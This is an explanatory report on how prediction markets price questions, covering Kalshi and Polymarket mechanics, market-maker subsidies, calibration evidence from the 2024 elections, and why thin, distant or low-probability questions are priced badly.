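# Which questions prediction markets answer badly or cannot price, and what can be used instead

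## How a prediction market works and what a question needs to be priced

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The price also serves as a forecast. When a contract that pays one dollar if a candidate wins costs 60 cents, readers take the candidate's chance to be about 60%. People bet openly on elections this way in New York from the 1880s to the 1940s, and in 1988 the University of Iowa ran a small market for its own members that grew into an academic platform, the Iowa Electronic Markets. The best-known platforms today are Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) counted 588 million trades on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026, worth $24.6 billion.

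Prediction markets answer some questions badly and cannot price others at all. Most of the reasons become clear when you trace how money moves through a single contract.

### From listing to payout

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. According to the law firm Cahill (2026), any platform that offers such contracts to the public in the United States has to register with the CFTC as an exchange. The exchange can then list a new contract by certifying to the CFTC that the contract meets the rules and explaining how it will settle and from what data. Markets Media reports that the CFTC has told exchanges to stop filing templates that cover many possible contracts at once, because its staff cannot check each contract's data sources and settlement method.

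Every contract has a resolution rule, a written text that states what counts as the event, the deadline and the source for deciding the outcome. For golf tournaments, for instance, Kalshi ranks the governing body first among its sources, followed by ESPN, Fox Sports and several other broadcasters and news services. Corrections that a source publishes after the contract expires do not count.

Trading happens through an order book, the list of all standing offers to buy and sell. In an example from Kalshi's help page *The Orderbook*, the best offer to sell Yes is 74 cents and the best offer to buy it is 71. If a buyer takes 100 Yes contracts at 74 cents, the seller is in effect buying 100 No contracts at 26 cents. The buyer puts in $74 and the seller $26, and the combined $100 covers the payout whatever the outcome.

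Kalshi also charges a fee, which it gave in a 2022 filing as 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent, where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. *Kalshi Fees*, by the data company Allium, gives the same general formula. In this example the fee is $1.35, which brings the buyer's cost to 75.35 cents per contract. The buyer makes 24.65 cents per contract if the event happens and loses the 75.35 cents if it does not.

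The buyer can cash out before the market ends. Suppose the buyer paid 74 cents for Yes, and its price rises until No costs only 15 cents. The buyer can then buy No, and Kalshi immediately exchanges each pair for a dollar, because a Yes and a No together are always worth exactly one dollar. Each pair costs 74 + 15 = 89 cents and returns 100, a gain of 11 cents before fees.

The published price may be one at which nobody is offering to trade. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, so it shows 37 cents when the bid is 34 and the ask is 40. If the gap exceeds ten cents, it shows the price of the last trade instead, however old. This matters little in a liquid market, where people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. But in a thin market, which has few traders and little liquidity, the published price may reflect one person's order from last week.

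An order book needs a second person. An automated market maker does not: it is a program that always offers to trade, at prices set by a formula. The economist Robin Hanson designed the standard one, the logarithmic market scoring rule, which, as Prediction Markets World notes, limits how much its sponsor can lose. If traders have so far bought y Yes contracts and n No contracts, the price of Yes is

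e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where the sponsor chooses b. The price starts at 50 cents and climbs as people buy Yes. With b = 100, pushing it from 50 to 60 cents takes about 41 contracts and costs about $22. A larger b makes the price harder to move and the sponsor's worst loss bigger; for a yes-or-no question that loss is b × ln 2, or about $69 here. Someone has to be willing to pay it.

The last step is resolution, the decision on how the question turned out. The person, body or procedure that makes this decision is called the oracle. Resolution is a formality for most contracts, and platforms have review or dispute procedures for the rest.

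### When a price is a probability

The argument for reading prices as probabilities rests on traders' self-interest. A trader who thinks the event has probability q and can buy Yes at price π expects to make q − π per contract. The trader therefore buys when q is above π, which pushes the price up, and sells when q is below π, which pushes it down. Scott Alexander argues in an FAQ on his blog Astral Codex Ten that either the market is at least as good as the best known expert, or anyone can get rich by betting on that expert's numbers.

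Alexander strongly advocates these markets, but he notes that the argument for them fails unless enough money is at stake to make correcting an error worth the trouble. He found a market on a small platform, Futuur, that held about $100 and gave a 25% chance of humans reaching Mars by 2024, which he thought was absurd. Correcting it would have meant getting around a ban on American users, tying up the money for a year and trusting the platform to survive, all to make about $33. Neither he nor anyone else corrected the price.

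Even on a healthy market, fees and the gap between bid and ask make the price a less precise measure of what traders believe. In the Kalshi example above, a trader who takes the standing offers can expect to profit from buying Yes only if they put its probability above 75.35%, and from buying No only if they put the probability of Yes below 69.55%. A trader whose estimate falls between those figures has no reason to take either offer.

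A more basic problem is that traders disagree, so it is unclear what a single price stands for. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) works out a simple case in which all traders have the same budget and are risk-neutral, so they care only about expected winnings. Each trader therefore stakes everything on Yes if their belief is above the price, and everything on No if it is below. If a Yes contract costs π dollars, a dollar buys 1/π Yes contracts or 1/(1 − π) No contracts. The numbers of Yes and No contracts must match, which happens only when the share of traders with beliefs above the price equals the price. At 60 cents, 60% of traders think the event is more than 60% likely, and the other 40% think it is less likely than that.

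This still leaves a wide range for the average belief. The 60% might all put the probability just above 0.60 while the other 40% are certain the event will not happen, which gives a mean of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Or the 60% might be certain it will happen while the rest put the probability just below 0.60, which gives a mean of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. In general, the mean can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π².

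Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that hardly anyone bets like this, because real people hold something back. They assume log utility, under which a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q and faces a price of π then buys y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)) contracts, an amount that grows linearly with the gap between belief and price. When total buying equals total selling, the price is the traders' mean belief, weighted by wealth. Other degrees of risk aversion move the price away from this mean, but in their simulations usually by about a percentage point or less when beliefs span a ten-point range, and they call Manski's case the worst one.

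Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared market prices for American football games with forecasts from a free contest on the same games. An average of 1,320 players per game reported probabilities, under a scoring formula that rewarded honest answers. Market prices stayed close to the players' mean or median forecast. However, the players were not the traders, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz first dropped the roughly 40% of players who too often answered zero or 100%. They say this changed little.

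Manski accepted the log-utility result in the final version of his paper but kept his conclusion that the price depends jointly on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. He calls prices near zero and one very informative, while Wolfers and Zitzewitz single them out as weak spots, and both can be right. At a price of 5 cents, Manski's bounds run from 0.25% to 9.75%, which is a narrow range in percentage points but a wide one relative to the price. It is too wide to distinguish a 1% chance of a disaster from an 8% chance.

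Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), responding to an early draft of Manski's paper, called the average belief a red herring because supporters claim that the price predicts well, and Manski had not shown that anything else predicts better. That seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the question one of how accurate prices have been compared with other forecasts.

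### Keeping score: the 2024 elections

Probabilities are commonly graded in two ways. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A well-calibrated forecaster can still have a poor Brier score. For example, someone who gives every team in a league a 50% chance in every match may be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which team is more likely to win.

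Calibration also depends on which questions are grouped together. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket, found that combining questions on different subjects can hide large differences in calibration between those subjects.

The most favorable recent evidence for markets comes from Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. They compared markets with poll-based statistical models over the last month of the 2024 US election campaign. They computed a Brier score for each forecaster's daily probability against the certified result, then averaged the scores over the days on which Kalshi's contract traded. Kalshi supplied the data on its own trading.

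| Contests | Kalshi | Polymarket | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist | Money spent on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.252 | 0.252 | $168 million |
| Presidency, 56 states and districts | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.046 | $48 million |
| Senate, 19 races | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 | $10 million |
| House, 24 districts | 0.241 | 0.229 (16 districts) | 0.192 | none | $236,000 |

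In the national race, every market beat every model, including Nate Silver's, which scored 0.241. In each of the seven battleground states, Kalshi also beat both models that covered the states. A trader who followed any of the three national models in betting against Kalshi would have lost between 92 cents and the full dollar for each dollar staked.

The national result is weak evidence of the markets' skill because it is a single event. Donald Trump won, so the forecasters rank by the probability they gave him: 57 to 60% on the markets without tight betting limits, and 50 to 51% in the models. An uninformed guess of 95% would have ranked above them all. The seven battleground states all went the same way, so they add less evidence than seven separate tests would. In the Senate, where outcomes varied more, Kalshi's lead over FiveThirtyEight shrinks to 0.004. These results suggest that the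 markets did at least as well as good models wherever a lot of money was bet.

The House districts are the exception. Kalshi opened those contracts six days before the election, and FiveThirtyEight did better in 20 of the 24. Kalshi's Brier score of 0.241 is barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A trader who bet on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have earned 58 cents per dollar staked. Crane and Strumpf concede that there were too few contests over too few days to tell whether a thin market or a bad week was responsible, although FiveThirtyEight's model also did better on which party would control the House, a single question with somewhat more money behind it.

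Their account of the traders gives a reason to suspect that lack of money was the cause. Kalshi's election traders were not representative of voters, since 86% were male and half were under 30. But the 0.2% of users who had made more than 5,000 trades supplied 79% of the volume, and they paid close to fair prices. Those prices implied that their positions would win 51.8% of the time, and 50.8% won. People who traded only once paid prices that implied a 43.8% win rate but won 27.5% of the time. If wealth and activity decide whose belief counts, as in the model of Wolfers and Zitzewitz, many inaccurate forecasters do little harm as long as a few serious traders find the market worth their time. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219 in the national race, between the other markets and the models.

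### What a question needs

In a 2018 essay, Zvi Mowshowitz drew on his experience as a gambler to list five conditions for a working prediction market: a well-defined question, quick resolution, a high chance that the market resolves at all, limited hidden information, and sources of disagreement and interest. He discussed the law and the currency of the payout more briefly. This report uses seven conditions, which are his slightly rearranged, plus the requirement that somebody must be able to see the answer.

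- People want to trade. Somebody has to take the other side, whether a hobbyist, a business hedging a risk or a sponsor who pays for the information. Of the 729,133 markets in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket data, 114,250 never had a single trade, and a market on whether a small town's library will extend its Sunday hours would probably join them.
- The answer comes soon. If shares return 5% a year, as Alexander points out, nobody gains by correcting a 4% error in a contract that runs for a year, and his example of a much worse case is whether there will be artificial general intelligence in 2050.
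- The rule is clear. An early market on the platform Augur asked whether England would "defeat" Croatia in the World Cup, without settling whether a win in extra time or on penalties would count.
- The outcome is observable. No oracle can ever find out whether the First World War would have broken out if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo.
- Winnings keep their value. Someone who correctly bets on a nuclear war may have no way to collect and nothing to spend the money on.
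- Traders cannot change the outcome. A contract on whether a named chief executive will resign by Friday invites that executive to bet and then decide. Inside knowledge does similar damage: according to Mowshowitz, the market on the first season of the television contest *Survivor* vanished once the production crew learned who had won.
- The bet is lawful. Whether a particular head of state will be assassinated this year is a clear question with an observable answer, and a US exchange that listed it would run into the CFTC. Under a rule the agency approved on December 4, 2026, EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports, it can review contracts on assassination, terrorism, war, gaming and unlawful acts for 90 days and block those it finds contrary to the public interest. The older rule, by Cahill's account, banned all five kinds outright.

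A large enough subsidy can make up for some of these failures, though nobody has offered one for most questions. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay suggested that subsidies would help with weak interest and slow answers, but much less with vague wording or hidden information. Mowshowitz replied that a big enough subsidy will get people to trade despite almost any problem, but that fixing the question first makes this far cheaper.

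## Why most questions attract too few traders

Betting on event contracts is zero-sum before fees, because every dollar one trader wins comes from another. After fees, traders as a group get back less than they staked, and they also give up whatever the money could have earned elsewhere in the meantime. Anyone who trades for profit needs someone on the other side who will lose, and most questions attract no such person.

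### Why rational traders refuse each other's offers

The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a theorem about this problem in 1982. Suppose two traders are rational, and each knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows it, and so on. They share a common prior, meaning they would agree on every probability if they had the same information. Neither has anything at stake apart from the bet. Each then learns something different about whether a new bridge will open on time. One offers to sell Yes at 60 cents. The other, whose information suggests a 70% chance, is tempted to buy.

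A rational seller offers Yes at 60 cents only if they think the bridge has less than a 60% chance of opening on time, so the buyer should treat the offer as evidence that it will be late. Likewise, the seller should treat a buyer's acceptance as evidence that it will open on time. Because the two share a prior, there is a single probability that the bridge opens on time given that both are willing to trade at 60 cents. The seller loses on average if that probability is above 60%, and the buyer loses if it is below. At exactly 60%, neither gains, and even a tiny fee would deter them. The same argument works at any other price, so they don't trade.

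Real traders are not like those in the theorem. Many continue to disagree after they have seen the price, and the models by Manski and by Wolfers and Zitzewitz produce trade by assuming that they do. But the theorem shows that for trade to happen, somebody must be overconfident, enjoy betting, or want the contract for some purpose other than expected profit.

The usual purpose is hedging, which means taking a bet that pays off when something else goes wrong. An importer who would lose $1 million if a tariff passes, and who thinks the chance is 30%, might buy a million Yes contracts at 32 cents. On average this loses $20,000, but it fixes the importer's total cost at $320,000 whether or not the tariff passes. A seller who also thinks the chance is 30% expects to earn the $20,000, so both are better off even though they agree about the probability.

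### Savers, gamblers and sharps

Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024) that most questions give nobody a reason to trade. They divide traders in any market into savers, who want to build wealth; gamblers, who want excitement; and sharps, who want to profit from better analysis.

Savers stay away from prediction markets because bets, unlike shares and bonds, don't grow over time. Paying interest on the stakes would help a little, but a bet would then only match the return on a bank account.

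Gamblers like fast results and events they already follow. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match then in progress at a minor tournament in Naples, where no player ranked above 87th in the world. Even for the 2020 US presidential election, 42% of the pre-election volume came in the last week.

Sharps need one of the other groups to trade against. They also need a big market, since a 1% edge on $1 billion is worth more than a 10% edge on $50 million. If only sharps trade, each worries that the others know more, which is close to the situation in the theorem. The market then stays small, and correcting a wrong price earns too little to justify the effort, as with the Mars contract on Futuur.

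Britain allows nearly all prediction market bets, yet the betting exchange Betfair offered only a few dozen markets outside sport. Whitaker and Mazlish cite this against supporters of prediction markets, who often blamed gambling law for the shortage of markets. They also doubt that hedging can bring in enough traders, because banks have already built products for the risks that businesses most want to cover. Kalshi's three most popular contracts at the time were all about US interest rates, which traders could already bet on through futures.

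*Response to "Why prediction markets aren't popular"* (My Awesome Newsletter, 2024) argues that two other zero-sum markets trade heavily even though savers and casual gamblers have little use for them. One is weather derivatives, which pay out according to temperature or rainfall. The other is contracts on the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing.

These examples are weaker than they look, because a gas supplier that sells less in a warm winter has an obvious reason to buy protection, and Whitaker and Mazlish had already made an exception for hedging. The newsletter's historical points are stronger. VIX contracts took five or six years to attract much trading. Inflation-indexed US government bonds seemingly did not exist before 1997 and are now very popular. So the lack of a market today is poor evidence that nobody would ever use one. Still, someone must have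 a risk worth covering, and it is hard to think who that would be for most questions about science or foreign politics.

### Where the money goes

Whitaker and Mazlish did not expect prediction markets to grow much, and they were wrong. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), which summarizes figures from the venture firm a16z crypto, reports $123.6 billion in volume for October 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. That figure counts every contract at its full one-dollar payout. Traders paid $22.7 billion, or about 18 cents per contract on average.

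The growth came mainly from gamblers, as their theory would suggest, once the platforms offered the kinds of bets gamblers like. Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May to $53 billion in July. In *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), Kaitlyn Radde of the Pew Research Center attributes most of the rise to sports. On Sunday, September 13, contracts on American professional football made up 59% of volume, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026). Kalshi traded about $142 billion in the third quarter, and about $68 billion of that involved parlays, which are bets that pay only if several things all happen, according to Dustin Gouker's *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (2026).

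Trading outside sports has grown as well. In its mid-2026 post *Charts*, a16z crypto counted $3.6 billion of it in one week, about 18 times the July 2025 level. At the brokerage Robinhood, the non-sports share of event-contract trading doubled to about 30% between the second and third quarters.

But a few famous questions attract most of this money. According to Radde's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026), 94% of the $8.5 billion traded on the 2024 elections went to the presidential race. Of the $2.7 billion traded on the 2026 midterms, $1.9 billion went to races for Congress, five times as much as in 2024. Gamblers usually won't wait long for a result, but by the midterms they had already put $3.1 billion into the 2028 presidential race. They had put less than half a million dollars into the 2028 races for Congress, though platforms have probably listed few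 of those yet.

Dan Schwarz, writing in Asterisk (2026), has made the most careful attempt to separate useful markets from the rest. Schwarz built Google's current internal prediction market and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in human markets falling short. He estimates that sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. He then went through about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to early March 2026, removed the categories he considered useless, and sorted the rest by how a reader might use the forecast. He kept 6,797 of the markets, or 3.5%.

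| What the forecast could help with | Markets | Total volume | Median volume per market | Where much of the money went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | $82,000 | Geopolitical conflict |
| Interpreting news through measures such as inflation | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | $13,000 (end of 2025) | US interest rates, 85% |
| Anticipating policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | $30,000 (2025) | A US government shutdown, $288 million |
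| Checking claims by leaders | 184 | $173 million | $44,200 | The Epstein files, about two-thirds |

Another few dozen markets on AI progress had $25 million in total, and Schwarz considers them too poorly designed to help anyone make a decision.

He used his own judgment to decide which markets count as useful. He leaves out elections because polls already give good odds and he doubts that anyone would act differently on a 45% chance than on a 41% chance. His data end before the surge of summer 2026, but they show that useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election, with a median of $81,000 per market. By early 2026 the monthly total was $466 million and the median had fallen to $42,000, so the boom in sports betting had not increased activity in useful markets.

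The clearest failure in Schwarz's account is Kalshi's COVID-19 markets. When Kalshi opened in July 2021, it listed weekly contracts on case numbers and vaccinations, the kind of question academics had wanted markets to answer. The contracts averaged $8,000 in volume. One was on whether Germany's cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, it traded at 3%, and it later resolved Yes. One 3% event happening proves little about the markets' accuracy, but Schwarz mentions several other big misses. No hospital system or health agency seems to have used the prices.

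He concludes from the risk markets, the healthiest group, that a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders to produce a good probability. Markets can therefore follow a crisis already in the news, but they are unlikely to be where anyone first hears of it.

Polymarket's complete record shows a similar pattern. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) covers 802,863 contracts that were listed between January 2023 and May 2026 and have resolved. The top 1% of contracts by volume accounted for 62.4% of all trading, and the top 10% accounted for 88.6%. The mean lifetime volume was $84,404, but the median was $3,542, and almost a third of contracts never reached $1,000. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that trading is also concentrated among a small share of traders, with the top 1% of Polymarket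 accounts making up 79.2% of it.

A question's topic predicts its trading volume far better than its wording does. When Mahrous and Di Pietro tried to predict volume from a contract's text, basic features such as planned duration and text length explained 22% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). Adding the topic explained another 29 percentage points, while wording and the design of the resolution rule together added less than 3. A sponsor who rewrites a badly written question therefore probably won't attract many more traders if few people care about its topic.

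The subjects that attract traders fit the account of gamblers well. Some 43% of contracts are bets on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down in the next 15 minutes. Contracts on a city's temperature on a given day do even better, with 88% reaching $1,000. By contrast, Schwarz found that markets on climate and natural disasters attracted few traders. The Polymarket figures overstate how much trading questions in general would attract, because they cover only questions that the platform chose to list.

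### Does more trading make prices better?

Schwarz tested whether markets with low volume are less accurate by comparing each market's volume with its accuracy 90, 30 and 7 days before it settled. Higher-volume markets tended to be more accurate among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of his sample. He found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets.

He suggests two explanations. The busiest short markets may be on entertaining topics that attract poorly informed bettors, with experts arriving only later. Or a few people betting thousands of dollars each may produce high volume without many traders. A third possibility is that in the last weeks so much of the answer is public that even a handful of traders can get it right. If so, money matters most for distant questions, which gamblers avoid. The finding is a correlation, though, and well-known questions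 may be easier to forecast.

Volume is also a poor measure of how many people are seriously trying to get the price right. Even the counts are unreliable. In 2024 Polymarket reported $2.7 billion of trading on the presidential race, while the research firm Inca Digital found about $1.75 billion on the blockchain. Another firm, Chaos Labs, attributed the gap to the site counting a share that cost one cent as a dollar of volume (Fortune, 2024). Researchers who use the raw blockchain records also have to remove duplicates. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) eliminates about half of all entries by removing the records of intermediary addresses.

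Some trades are fake. In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with accomplices to create the appearance of activity, sometimes because they hope a platform will reward busy accounts with cryptocurrency tokens. Estimates of its extent vary widely:

- *Whether Is Not When* (2026) flags 13.8% of traded shares in a set of Polymarket contracts with successive deadlines. Its method looks for accounts that keep closing out their positions and that trade mostly with other accounts doing the same.
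- *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) uses a narrower test aimed at accounts that trade with themselves. Across 600 markets the median share is 0.97% and the highest is 22.2%. This is a lower bound, because the test misses groups of accounts working together.
- Wired, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026), describes $284 million of questionable trades on Ethiopia's election. In a market on a Romanian election, researchers at times flagged 99.6% of the volume as suspected wash trading. Polymarket said it had blocked the accounts involved in the Ethiopian trades.

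Nobody has a confirmed list of wash trades to check these methods against. For a typical market, the distortion seems too small to change the overall pattern. But when an obscure question has surprisingly high volume, like the one on Ethiopia, that volume may not reflect informed opinion.

### What a subsidy buys

If nobody has a reason to lose money to the experts, a sponsor can cover the losses. Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, the automated market maker described earlier, lets the sponsor do this with a fixed budget. Experts then trade against a formula, so they no longer need to fear that the other side knows more than they do.

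For a question with n possible outcomes, let q₁ to qₙ be the numbers of contracts that the program has sold on each. The cost function is

C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)),

and a trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. Before anyone trades, every q is zero and C equals b × ln(n). By the end, the sponsor has therefore collected C − b × ln(n). If outcome i happens, the sponsor owes qᵢ dollars. C can never be smaller than qᵢ, because e^(qᵢ/b) is one of the terms in the sum. The sponsor's loss therefore cannot exceed b × ln(n), however much people trade.

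With b = $1,000 and two outcomes, the sponsor risks $693. With ten outcomes it would be $2,303.

Suppose the price of Yes is 50 cents and a researcher finds out that the true probability is 80%. Moving the price to 80 cents takes 1,386 Yes contracts and costs $916. The researcher gains $470 if the event happens and loses the $916 if it doesn't, so the expected profit is 0.8 × 470 − 0.2 × 916, or about $193. Someone trading only for profit won't do research that costs more than that, and a cautious trader will spend less because of the one-in-five chance of losing $916.

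Smaller corrections earn much less. A trader who correctly moves the price from 50% to 60% can expect to earn only about $20. To pay for $5,000 of research that would move the price from 50% to 80%, the sponsor would have to set b at about $26,000 and risk losing about $18,000.

Much of that money may go to people who do no research. If trading stays open until the result is public, whoever reads the news first can push the price almost to a dollar or almost to zero and collect what is left of the subsidy. In the $1,000 example, the sponsor then loses the full $693 whatever the outcome. On average, $193 of that goes to the researcher and $500 to the fastest news reader. A sponsor can avoid this by closing the market before the outcome is known, if they can tell when that will be.

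### Who would pay

Few sponsors have offered subsidies, and Whitaker and Mazlish give several reasons. A market price is public, so everyone who would benefit from it can wait for somebody else to pay. A subsidy also has to attract many competing traders, when the sponsor could hire one good forecasting team for less. The team can also explain its reasoning and answer follow-up questions. And the extra accuracy may not be worth much, since people usually do the same thing whether a risk is 60% or 63%.

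Governments are the natural candidates to subsidize markets that benefit the public. Whitaker and Mazlish accept that there may be a case for subsidizing futures on national income, which the economist Scott Sumner has proposed as a guide for monetary policy. My Awesome Newsletter cites a precedent in agriculture, where the US government in effect invented a weather derivative by creating a rainfall index and offering farmers insurance based on it. The newsletter suggests that the Department of Defense could spend on a similar scale on a prediction market for war. The comparison is limited because farmers buy the insurance for protection, and unless people also trade it, there is no market price to use as a forecast.

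An organization that runs a market for its own staff can keep the prices to itself, so other people can't benefit from them for free. Its employees may also already know the answer to a question such as whether a product will ship on time, so it doesn't have to pay for much new research. In a 2015 paper, Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied such markets at Google, Ford and a third company. At all three, the markets forecast better than the companies' experts, reducing the mean squared error by up to 25%, although Google's traders were too optimistic about their own company.

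Schwarz reports that Microsoft, the CIA, the wider US intelligence community and British intelligence analysts have also experimented with internal markets. The trials were all small, and their success varied. Even in internal markets, organizers had to find ways to attract traders. Google's 2005 market included many entertaining questions to get employees to take part, and Schwarz did the same when he set up its successor in 2020.

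## Distant and very unlikely events

A trader who bets on a contract that settles in five years ties up money for that long, unless someone else takes over the bet, and loses what the money could have earned elsewhere. This opportunity cost is negligible for a contract that settles next week, but for a distant event it can exceed what the trader would gain by correcting a wrong price. It can distort the price most when the event is very unlikely.

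### When waiting costs more than the error

Suppose a trader could earn a return of r a year elsewhere, and a contract pays no interest and settles in T years. A dollar received then is worth D = (1 + r)^−T dollars today. If the trader cares only about expected winnings and puts the probability of the event at π, a Yes contract is worth πD to them, and they buy it only below that price. A No contract is worth (1 − π)D. Because No costs one dollar minus the price of Yes, the trader buys No only when the price of Yes is above 1 − (1 − π)D. Between these two prices, the trader buys neither.

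At 4% a year over five years, D is about 0.82. A trader who believes the event is 60% likely buys Yes below 49 cents and buys No when Yes costs more than 67 cents. If Yes costs 50 cents, this trader thinks the price is ten cents too low but has no reason to buy. The table gives the range of Yes prices, in cents, at which traders stay out when they could earn 4% a year elsewhere.

| Trader's belief | 1 year to wait | 5 years to wait | 10 years to wait |
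|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.7 to 61.5 | 49.3 to 67.1 | 40.5 to 73.0 |
| 5% | 4.8 to 8.7 | 4.1 to 21.9 | 3.4 to 35.8 |
| 0.2% | 0.2 to 4.0 | 0.2 to 18.0 | 0.1 to 32.6 |

For a given wait, the range is 1 − D wide whatever the trader believes, or about 18 cents over five years. For a trader who thinks the event has a 0.2% chance, nearly all of the range lies above that estimate. This trader buys as soon as the price falls below the range, but doesn't bet against the event until the price reaches about 18 cents, because betting against an unlikely event means paying most of a dollar to win a few cents.

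This makes it impossible to read small probabilities from the price. Even someone certain that the event won't happen has no reason to bet against it below 17.8 cents. Traders who think the probability is 0.1%, 1% or 5% start betting against it at 17.9, 18.6 and 21.9 cents respectively, so a price of 10 cents is compatible with all three beliefs. These thresholds fall as the deadline approaches, so the price can drop from 18 cents to 4 over four years without any news. Similarly, a contract on an event that is 99.8% certain can stay at 83 cents without attracting a buyer.

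*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No traded at around 96 cents. Someone who bought No at that price would have made about 4.2% by the end of the year, close to the return on US government debt. The price of Yes, about 4 cents, therefore doesn't mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

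Two models explain why a long wait also pushes prices toward 50%. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, add a delay to Manski's model of traders with fixed budgets. In the five-year example, if Yes costs 80 cents, everyone who puts the probability between 76% and 97% stays out. Most of them think the price is too low, so if beliefs cluster around a single value, the market loses more buyers than sellers and the price falls. Below 50 cents, the same effect pushes the price up. Page and Clemen got this result in simulations with 10,000 traders, whether the traders were risk-neutral or cautious.

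Antweiler (2012) reaches a similar conclusion in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* by comparing how much money each side puts at risk. If Yes costs 20 cents and is two cents too cheap, correcting the error earns 10% on the stake. If Yes is two cents too expensive, correcting the error means buying No at 80 cents, which earns only 2.5%. A trader who could make 5% elsewhere would correct the first error and ignore the second.

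These models provide one explanation for the favorite–longshot bias, which researchers have documented in horse racing since the 1940s. Bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes (longshots) and too little for likely ones (favorites). They may also do this because they overestimate small chances or enjoy the prospect of a big win, and Manski's model produces some bias even without a delay. Finding the bias in a market therefore doesn't show that waiting caused it.

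### How far prices are off

Page and Clemen tested their model on 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007 and lasted 205 days on average. Contracts on the same event aren't independent, so Page and Clemen sorted the contracts into 597 groups and drew ten trades at random from each, which kept the US presidential race from dominating the sample. They then compared prices with how often the events happened.

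Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger in trades made more than 100 days before the market ended, and it grew with the time remaining even after Page and Clemen controlled for subject and trading volume. Volume had no significant effect on the bias.

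The direction of the gaps fits the theory, but they are too large for ordinary interest rates to explain. A trader who paid 80 cents for contracts worth 87.4 cents on average earned 9%. Even if every bet had run for the full 205 days, that would be about 17% a year. Betting against the 20-cent contracts earned about 11% a year on the same assumption. Page and Clemen suggest that traders may want such high returns because gamblers would rather bet again soon, and because skilled traders have better uses for their money. For example, a trader who makes 2% per bet can make 10% with five quick bets.

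The model also fails for prices near zero and one, where it predicts the most distortion. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody should pay more than about 95 cents for a contract that pays at most $1 a year from now. People on Intrade did, and prices near zero and one matched the outcomes well. Page and Clemen suspect that the only people still trading at such prices have other motives, such as a love of gambling or a wish to influence public opinion. Their model does not explain why these traders would get the price right.

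Recent data cover far more markets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, the study of calibration mentioned earlier, analyzes 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each subject and length of wait, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* fits the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If a is near zero, a slope b of 1 means that prices match frequencies. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. These are the slopes for Kalshi:

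| Subject | Last hour | 1 to 2 days before | 2 to 7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
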